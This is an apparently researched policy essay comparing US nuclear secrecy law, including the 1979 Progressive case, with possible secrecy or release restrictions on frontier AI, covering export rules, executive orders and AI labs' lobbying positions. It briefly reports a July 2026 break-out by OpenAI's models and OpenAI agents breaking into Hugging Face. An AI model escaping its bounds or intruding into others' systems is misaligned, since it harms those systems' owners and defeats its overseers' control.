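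The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret rule but made nuclear data easier to declassify and to use commercially. American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The 1946 law had let the commission declassify data only if publication would not harm national defence. The new law required only that publication pose no "undue risk", which left more room for judgement. From April 1955 companies could get permits to use Restricted Data in their business. Commercial interest had helped to loosen the secrecy law after only eight years, before there was much of an industry to lobby for the change.

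### The *Progressive* case

According to Quist, the government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from revealing Restricted Data. In February 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

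In *'Born Classified'*, a column published during the case, Goodale (1979) called the government's theory unique. The government had to show only that the article fitted the legal definition of Restricted Data, and that the magazine had reason to believe publication would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

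On 26 March, Robert Warren, the federal judge in the case, banned publication until he could make a final decision. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

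A government lawyer could use much of this reasoning against a lab that wanted to publish a powerful training method, because the method could also save a rival time. Warren concluded that, given the harm he expected, he could have imposed the ban without the Atomic Energy Act. But this was a preliminary ruling by one district judge, and it does not bind other courts.

No higher court reviewed the decision, because the secret was published first. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. Another newspaper then published a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret, and the government dropped its case. The Seventh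 Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) dismissed the case in one word on 1 October. The government had delayed Morland's article by about half a year, until November, and the lawsuit had prompted other people to publish the same information.

### Whether the Atomic Energy Act could reach AI

The Act still covers atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. An AI model can produce information about all of them. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well break the law, even if the model had pieced them together from public sources as Morland did. A company that had publicly warned of its models' nuclear risks would struggle to deny that it had reason to expect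 harm.

What is born secret also depends on how the company releases the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be born secret. If it publishes the weights, filtering becomes extremely difficult, and Zhang and Henderson think the weights could then be born secret, or at least the part that holds the nuclear information. The Act could therefore block the release of an open-weight model.

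The Atomic Energy Act could not make AI research secret, because a better way to train models is not data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material, however useful it would be to a rival. The government might use the Act against a model that can design a nuclear bomb, but not against one that is only very good at AI research.

The government would need a new law to classify AI research in general, according to Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D*. They find no existing authority to do so, and expect courts to require a clear grant of power from Congress. The government can classify research that it funds or controls, and it can order secrecy for some private inventions when someone applies for a patent. Neither power covers methods that a lab develops with its own money and never tries to patent.

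A new law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher consider research classification a sound policy, but in 2025 they doubted that the government could meet this standard without hard evidence, noting that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential as the atomic bomb had. Officials can now cite the July 2026 break-out by OpenAI's models, but that was an attack on computer systems, and a court would want to know how publishing a particular method would cause something worse.

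Mark and Scher think restrictions on releasing a model would be easier to defend than suppressing the ideas behind it. Model weights are instructions to a machine rather than to people, so the First Amendment probably does not protect them, although court rulings on computer code leave this unsettled. Even if the weights are protected, courts might accept a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal.

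The government's actions in 2026 fit that pattern. It restricted two of Anthropic's models by export order. Ten days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an executive order had set out a voluntary process for the government to preview models above a classified threshold. The executive order did not restrict the labs' research.

### Nuclear research and frontier AI compared

When Congress passed the 1946 Act, nobody was selling nuclear power, so no company lost customers because of secrecy. Frontier labs already sell their models around the world. A release restriction cuts their revenue and disrupts businesses that rely on the models, and both the labs and those businesses can complain to Congress. This commercial pressure makes long restrictions on release much harder to sustain than nuclear secrecy was, though it matters less for research secrecy.

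Secrecy is also harder to impose on frontier AI because it is privately funded. The government funded the Manhattan Project and could set its terms. Szilard once suggested paying young physicists extra for the papers they could not publish, and a lab that could not sell its best model would want far more compensation. Partnerships with the Energy Department's laboratories could still bring in government funding, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes a push for frontier AI companies to work with them. The government could more easily classify research that companies do for those laboratories than work they do alone.

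Nuclear physics and AI have both relied on foreign researchers. Fermi was Italian, and Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner were Hungarian. Several of the refugees wanted secrecy because they feared the Nazis. Foreign researchers at today's AI labs may not oppose their home governments, and they can find work in other countries. If rules shut them out of American projects, they could take their knowledge abroad, which makes strict secrecy riskier for AI than it was for nuclear physics.

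Nuclear secrecy was more effective because bombs require scarce material. Someone who stole a bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and the plants to make it. Advanced chips are scarce too, but companies around the world already own large numbers of them and could use stolen model weights immediately. Mark and Scher also point out that people can share AI research, and start developing AI, on personal computers. A leak would therefore do more damage in AI than in nuclear physics and be harder to contain.

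Secrecy is easier to arrange among the few American companies that can train a frontier model than it was among the scattered physicists Szilard had to persuade. Officials could call all of the companies in an afternoon, but they could not arrange secrecy with Chinese labs this way, so Joliot-Curie's objection would still apply.

The companies' own habits would also make it easier to keep research secret. Fermi thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, whereas Anthropic chose to redact much of METR's best evidence. A lab that wants to hide its methods will not sue for the right to publish them, so the First Amendment may rarely be an obstacle. Officials could persuade the labs to keep a good deal of their research secret just by asking, as they did with the centrifuge companies, especially if they let the labs keep selling their models.

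## US policy since 2025: spreading American AI at home and abroad

The Trump administration's declared policy since 2025 has been to let labs sell their models widely, and this is the strongest evidence against the forecast of secrecy. Officials treat market share abroad as a source of national power and regulation at home as helping China. They have also promised to protect American models from theft, but more briefly and with weaker commitments.

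### The diffusion rule and its end

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. The rule would have slowed the spread of American AI. It required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

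The control on weights was narrower than the one on chips. It covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If a Chinese lab released a strong open-weight model, weaker American closed models would therefore no longer be controlled. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights abroad, except to countries under an arms embargo, but the most advanced weights had to stay under strict security wherever they went.

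This part of the rule would have done little to stop labs from selling access to their models, because a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. It was therefore closer to a security mandate than to a release restriction.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, said in its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the office, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. The same day, the office issued new warnings about Huawei's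 AI chips, letting Chinese models run on American chips, and smuggling.

Commerce also promised a replacement rule. It sent one for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Two months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that this instruction was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies that export chips or covered model weights to keep checking their deals against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

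In May 2026, the United States still had an export control on model weights but was choosing not to enforce it. Officials could perhaps have told their staff to start enforcing it, though labs that had relied on the 2025 announcement would have had good grounds to object. The choice is evidence of the government's preferences, but it does not show that the government lacked the means to restrict models.

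### The argument for exports

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting American AI. The plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), argues that if the United States does not meet other countries' demand for AI, they will turn to its rivals, and American allies may come to depend on Chinese technology. The White House called this an "unforced error". It wanted to export the whole "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American-led alliance.

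The White House made a similar argument for open-weight models, which it said could have "geostrategic value" if they became global standards in business and research. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. The plan supported open models anyway, and left the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer". This clear position against release restrictions came almost a year before the government's first order against a frontier model.

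The Commerce Department launched an AI export programme on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies form a consortium and offer foreign buyers a package covering every layer of AI technology, from hardware to applications. William Kimmitt, the official in charge of trade promotion, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that the United States could stay ahead in AI only if it could sell its products to allies. The programme bars Chinese companies and technology, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

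Commerce had received 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026 (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November it named the first 33 consortia. American diplomats offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the chosen packages receive faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

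The programme may add little to American market share, because companies might have made most of the deals without it. Less than three weeks before applications closed, *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not merely to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If most of the deals are of this kind, the companies' own wish to sell is strong, and any policy of secrecy would have to overcome it.

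On the day Commerce named the consortia, it also tightened its controls on chip sales abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule added restrictions on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule also required new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Its stated purpose was to make it harder for companies based in rival countries to train advanced models on American chips.

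Commerce promoted and restricted exports on the same day and saw no contradiction, because it was sorting buyers by country. Kessler had made the same distinction between trusted countries and adversaries in 2025. Secrecy over frontier models would require a different test, in which a product's capability determined whether anyone could buy it. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic moved in that direction. The chip rule also shows how fast the government can act, since Commerce imposed it without the usual notice and public comment.

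### Fewer rules at home

The Action Plan also aims to spread AI at home. The White House thought the main obstacle was slow adoption by large organisations, particularly in fields such as healthcare, and wanted a "try-first" culture. It blamed regulation for part of the delay and wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes how this became a campaign against state laws. Trump revoked Biden's AI policies in his first week in office. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" ones.

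In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to go further by passing new laws. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any new federal body to regulate AI and asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The stated reason is that a patchwork of state rules would make the country less competitive and hinder its strategy for "global AI dominance". Six months later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.

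This reasoning also counts against release restrictions, because a model goes unused while it waits for government approval. But it does not count against secrecy in general, and one of the framework's recommendations could make labs more secretive. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that such development has "key foreign policy and national security implications". State laws that make labs report on their models help outsiders learn what the labs have built. If Congress blocked such laws and created no federal equivalent, labs could keep more to themselves without any government order to do so.

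The framework's only recommendation about the security implications of frontier models is that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do, and should plan for any dangers in consultation with the labs. This would help the government notice a strategically important model. The framework contains nothing on stolen weights, trade secrets or classified research.

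### Protection for models and data centres

In the Action Plan's passage on protecting AI technology, the White House wrote that the government and industry must together weigh the spread of the newest AI against national security. The passage's only recommendation is that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others should help leading developers defend themselves against hackers and disloyal employees. It sets no standard that a lab must meet.

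The plan is stricter about the government's own systems. It calls for technical standards for military and intelligence data centres so that they can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A company's training cluster would not have to meet these standards, even if it held the most valuable model weights in the country. The plan also recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority use of cloud companies' computers in a national emergency. Officials would then have computing power, one of the things a government AI project needs, without having to announce such a project.

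The plan also has the government work with the labs to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The White House explained that the dangers in American models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Officials who believe this have less reason to want secrecy, because withholding a model would only gain time until rivals had something similar. They might still want a short delay to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

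By June 2026 the administration was paying more attention to security. On 2 June it issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models, which McDermott describes as a marked change from its earlier deregulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more continuity, since the government still relied on voluntary cooperation. The report does describe a shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

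Three days after that order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

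Those changes were partly meant to give national security staff models as capable as those the public could already use, because the White House was worried in June 2026 that soldiers and intelligence analysts were using worse ones. The forecasts of secrecy describe the opposite, a future in which a few officials have models far better than anything on sale. A government whose staff have worse models than the public gains from a fast commercial market, because companies pay for the development and the agencies buy the result.

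NSPM-11 also goes further on protection than the Action Plan. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to set up partnerships with labs to guard America's most advanced AI. These could include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff, strengthening data centres and doing security research that companies cannot do alone. The agencies could also give labs technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. Many of these measures resemble what Aschenbrenner thought only a state project could provide. But the memorandum offers them to "willing" companies, so a lab that found staff vetting too slow or intrusive could decline.

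The memorandum mentions distillation. A rival can distil any model on sale, so the White House was acknowledging that sales can leak capability. It chose to help companies stop abusive customers, without reducing sales.

Other provisions give the government more influence over the labs that supply it. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or substantially alter a model that the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. The Energy Department is to use the Genesis Mission, so far mainly a science programme, to apply AI to national security as well. Agencies may build their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable. Although none of these provisions requires the government to take over a lab, they would make it harder for a lab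 with large defence contracts to refuse an informal request to delay a release.

### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's public statements in autumn 2026 varied more than the written policy. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

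The president had become more willing to say that AI carries risks, but he still opposed broad regulation. His position on secrecy is harder to infer, because an administration that dislikes regulation can still approve an export order or a classified programme, which it may see as defence. His administration had already issued the order against Anthropic while arguing for fewer rules.

The administration also changed its vocabulary. According to a headline carried in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the State Department ordered its staff to use "super intelligence" in all official communications. Commerce renamed its export programme "American SI Exports". The term covers ordinary AI products. Salesforce's package, for example, offers AI agents for businesses and governments, some running on other companies' models. The new name is therefore not evidence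 that officials believe AI much smarter than people has arrived.

On 4 October, after meeting the executives, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI (*President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, ABC News, 2026). He added that it would protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives.

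Little is public about the force's legal powers or its work since October. Coordinating other agencies does not by itself give it authority over a lab, so any order to restrict a model would probably come from a department with its own powers. Commerce, rather than the force, announced both the export packages and the chip rule in November.

The choice of Clayton as leader may matter more than the announcement. He oversees agencies that routinely classify information, and NSPM-11 had already made the director responsible for tracking foreign AI and helping to protect American labs. If those agencies found that a rival had stolen a model, Clayton could both brief the president and coordinate the response. Bessent's membership counters Clayton's influence, because Bessent has publicly opposed a pause.

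### Selling products while keeping research secret

The export policy does not require labs to publish how they train their models. The Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to disclose some of the datasets they use, but it exempts proprietary and sensitive data. A foreign government that buys an American package can use the model without knowing how the lab made it. Keeping methods secret may even help exports by keeping competitors' products behind. The government could therefore promote labs' sales while asking them to hide their research, and the policy since 2025 is only weak evidence that it would not ask for such secrecy.

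Support for open-weight models is harder to combine with secrecy, because publishing a model's weights gives it to everyone, including rivals. The government could still encourage open release of weaker models while guarding the strongest. The diffusion rule was an attempt at something like this.

Release restrictions conflict most directly with the export policy, and the conflict grows the longer they last. A one-month delay would lose companies few sales. A longer one might be tolerable if companies could keep exporting the previous generation of models, since many business customers do not need the newest one. But this works only while the previous American generation is better than what China offers, and House investigators found in November 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were already close to the frontier. A long delay could therefore lead countries to turn to Chinese suppliers,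 as the Action Plan warned.

Unpredictable restrictions would hurt American AI exports more than short, regular ones. A government choosing the technology for its hospitals or tax office wants to know the service will still be available in five years. If the US government can cut off a model overnight, a somewhat worse model that the buyer can download and keep may look safer. Officials who want both exports and some control over releases therefore have a reason to prefer a fixed review period to emergency orders.

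If labs cannot stop rivals from using distillation to copy models through ordinary customer accounts, guarding the weights will protect much less, and officials who care about America's lead will have a stronger case for limiting sales.

The March framework and the published text of NSPM-11 treat AI as something to sell, to use at work or to give to soldiers and analysts. Neither discusses a model whose greatest value lies in building the next model. A government that withheld such a model might give up little in sales compared with the research lead it kept, so officials could favour exports in 2026 and still decide differently about an automated researcher. Officials may have addressed this question in the classified annex that NSPM-11 called for by early September 2026, but the public cannot read it.

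## What AI companies have asked governments for in the name of national security

AI companies lobbied for both parts of this policy, selling American AI widely and protecting it from rivals. In early 2025 the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, and most of the large labs published theirs. The labs agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China, but disagreed about how much that required guarding the best models or selling them everywhere. By the summer of 2026 their positions had moved further apart.

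### The 2025 submissions

In its submission, Anthropic (2025) predicted that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and asked the government to treat such AI as "a critical national asset". It also asked for tighter export controls on chips, more money to enforce them, and export controls on "certain model weights". It linked the controls on chips and weights because a rival that stole a model would get the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy.

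Anthropic also wanted intelligence agencies to share threat information with labs over classified channels and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry. It asked for new security standards for the data centres that train and run models, and for an official study of what further protection highly autonomous models might need. Fifteen months later, the government offered labs much of this help in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. Anthropic also asked the government to build up its own ability to test models for dangers such as bioweapons, and thought tests should become compulsory if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

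Other requests were plainly good for the companies' business. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would require about 5 gigawatts of electricity by 2027. It proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts for the AI industry, along with faster permits. It also urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one.

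OpenAI's submission put more weight on freedom to sell. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government. Labs that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that they would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. He also wanted labs to remain free to train on copyrighted material, and asked for help with energy and data centres.

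On exports, Lehane wanted America to be "winning diffusion". He proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in Biden's diffusion rule, but moving more countries into the top tier and dropping the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. China and a few countries aligned with it would get no access to American systems. Anthropic wanted to tighten the same rule, for instance by lowering the number of chips that middle-tier countries could order without a licence. The administration scrapped the rule two months later. Lehane was also less keen than Anthropic on export controls on model weights. He said such controls, "if any", should not hold back the use of American models abroad.

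Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar argument in a *Washington Post* essay in July 2024. He called for a US-led coalition to keep AI democratic, and for better protection of model weights, more data centres and clearer export rules.

Google, like OpenAI, asked for lighter regulation, according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025). Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicised its proposals, according to a comparison of the submissions in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), though Meyer presumed that Meta had sent one.

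When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed its measures on energy, government adoption and testing, but said that strict export controls and transparency rules were still missing.

### Opposite requests in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made labs disclose their safety tests. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become too clear for disclosure alone, and proposed rules like those for aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei wanted the law to confine this power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism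 and arbitrary decisions. Labs would also have to meet strong security standards for their model weights.

The essay also attacked the thinking behind the administration's export programme. Amodei complained that people had come to see AI as a tool of trade policy, to be "diffused" around the world, and argued that it was more like nuclear weapons. He imagined a data centre equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and so on. A country three years behind, he suggested, might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concluded that democracies should share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. He did not ask labs to stop selling models to friendly countries, and he wanted trade policy to spread AI's economic benefits within the coalition of democracies.

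OpenAI had published its own plan for governing frontier AI eight days earlier. That plan also involved outside evaluation, but the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) called this a sharply different answer from Anthropic's.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected most of this on 10 August. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argued that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He concluded that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told an interviewer that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

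Zuckerberg's argument depends on what a delay slows down. A lab that releases a model a month late loses sales and perhaps customers, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime. If rivals learn mainly by copying what is on sale, the delay slows them down too. Zuckerberg did think that taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer if American labs were ahead by more than a few months.

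Zuckerberg also proposed an alternative to reviews before release. Labs would give the government copies of new models while still training them, and would provide engineers to help find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. Officials would learn about internal models much earlier than they do now. He accepted that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems", so even this plan could still give officials access to systems before the public. But he described labs keeping powerful models for themselves as the most dangerous scenario.

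Labs also disagree about distillation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and opposed restrictions on foreign open-weight models. Microsoft had already come out in support of open models in July, and its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) pointed out that the American armed forces and federal agencies depend on open-source software. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic responded to the wider debate by saying that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models and only wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

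### Which requests favour secrecy

| Request | Main supporters | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Both | They treat AI as a strategic good, but they also make it safer to sell models, because rivals have fewer chips to exploit what they learn |
| Help against spies; cleared staff | Anthropic, OpenAI | Secrecy | Fewer people see the weights and methods, though sales can continue |
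| Action against distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Both | It protects a product on sale, but labs must watch customers and refuse some |
| Energy and permits | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Both | The same data centres can serve customers or internal research |
| Voluntary federal testing | OpenAI | Wider sale | Labs get intelligence and legal protection and keep the decision to release |
| Power to block a release | Anthropic | Secrecy | A blocked model stays inside the lab |
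| Early government access to models in training | Meta | Both | Officials see internal models sooner, and the public waits less |
| Government contracts | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mostly wider sale | Agencies become customers, though classified work needs cleared staff |
| Fewer limits on open-weight models | Meta, Microsoft | Wider sale | Anyone can download the result |

None of these companies asked the government to classify AI research or take over a lab. Their requests that favour secrecy are mostly about theft. The exception is Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases, but this would apply only to models that failed a safety test. A model that passed could be sold however useful it might be to China.

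Automated research complicates this because it is one of Amodei's four dangers. A regulator could find a model unsafe to release mainly because buyers could use it to build better AI. That finding would also help an official who wanted to keep that ability from rivals. The lab would still have the model, and Amodei's blocking power covers deployment. It would cover the lab's use of the model in its own research only if the law counted that use as deployment.

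### The letter asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that automated research might speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

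The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and it later reached 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. By a count on the first evening, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, but they included many of the people who run the research. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

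Pacing limits how fast labs develop AI, while secrecy limits who can see or use what they have developed. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and the government forbids its sale until July. The lab can still spend those six months using the model to build the next one, so progress does not slow. Under a pacing agreement, the lab might sell the model in January but accept a limit on how quickly it trains the next one.

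Secrecy would also make pacing harder. Countries will not slow down together unless each can check that the others are complying, so labs would have to reveal more about their training and internal models. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted to begin with stronger domestic rules requiring labs to disclose what they train and how they use it internally. Geoff Penington, another signer from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to agree to produce less. This is one reason labs need the government's help to slow down together, though each can keep secrets without it.

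The two requests overlap. The letter gives developing "security measures" as one reason to seek more time, and officials who could inspect a lab's training runs to enforce a slowdown could use the same access to decide which models to keep from the public. In June, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* said that a government willing to block models that are good at hacking might also forbid a lab from fully automating its research.

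The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. A government could also meet its request cheaply, by funding research on how to monitor data centres. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signers of playing down the danger, because "emerging risks" could mean models that break into other companies or machines that replace the human race. Six weeks later, Treasury Secretary Bessent objected that China would not pause. His objection did not address the letter's purpose, which was to find a way for both countries to slow down.

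### Sincere concern or commercial advantage

Critics suspect that the labs talk about national security to advertise their products or to burden competitors. O'Callahan (2026), himself a signer, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that every signer he knew was sincere. He suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the fears were real. His account is some evidence about the people he knows, but weaker evidence about what their employers lobby for.

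We would expect a company that is sincerely worried to ask for rules that bind itself, take the same position with legislators as in public, and keep that position when the rules begin to hurt its business, whereas a company seeking advantage would ask for money and speed for itself and restrictions on others.

AI labs could support chip export controls out of concern for national security or out of commercial interest. Labs buy chips and don't depend on selling them to China, so the controls do little harm to their business and hold back their Chinese competitors. Requests for electricity, permits and contracts also don't show which motive is at work, since even a company worried about national security needs these things to keep competing.

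The dispute over distillation looks more commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, want help against copying, while Meta, which is trying to catch up with open-weight models, wants everyone to be free to copy. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* observed that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over both. The companies could also have chosen their products to fit their beliefs, since people who think powerful models are dangerous are less likely to give away the weights. It is very unlikely that every company's view of the national interest suits its products by chance.

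Anthropic's proposed law is the best evidence of sincerity, because it could cost the company a lot of money. The government could keep Anthropic's main product off the market, and companies that broke the rules would face fines tied to their global revenue, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. A company trying to hurt small competitors would not have exempted them, but it might still hope to burden large ones. Anthropic already does much of the testing the law would require, so a lab that does less would have more to change.

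Anthropic has already made some sacrifices. It supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In spring 2026 it judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release, and the public waited two months for a version with safeguards. It also fell out with the Pentagon, a valuable customer, over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2025 it asked the federal government to shield labs from state laws on frontier models. Axios reported in September 2026 that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents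 to the public. It had also paused part of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI chose it after an embarrassing accident and could end it at any time.

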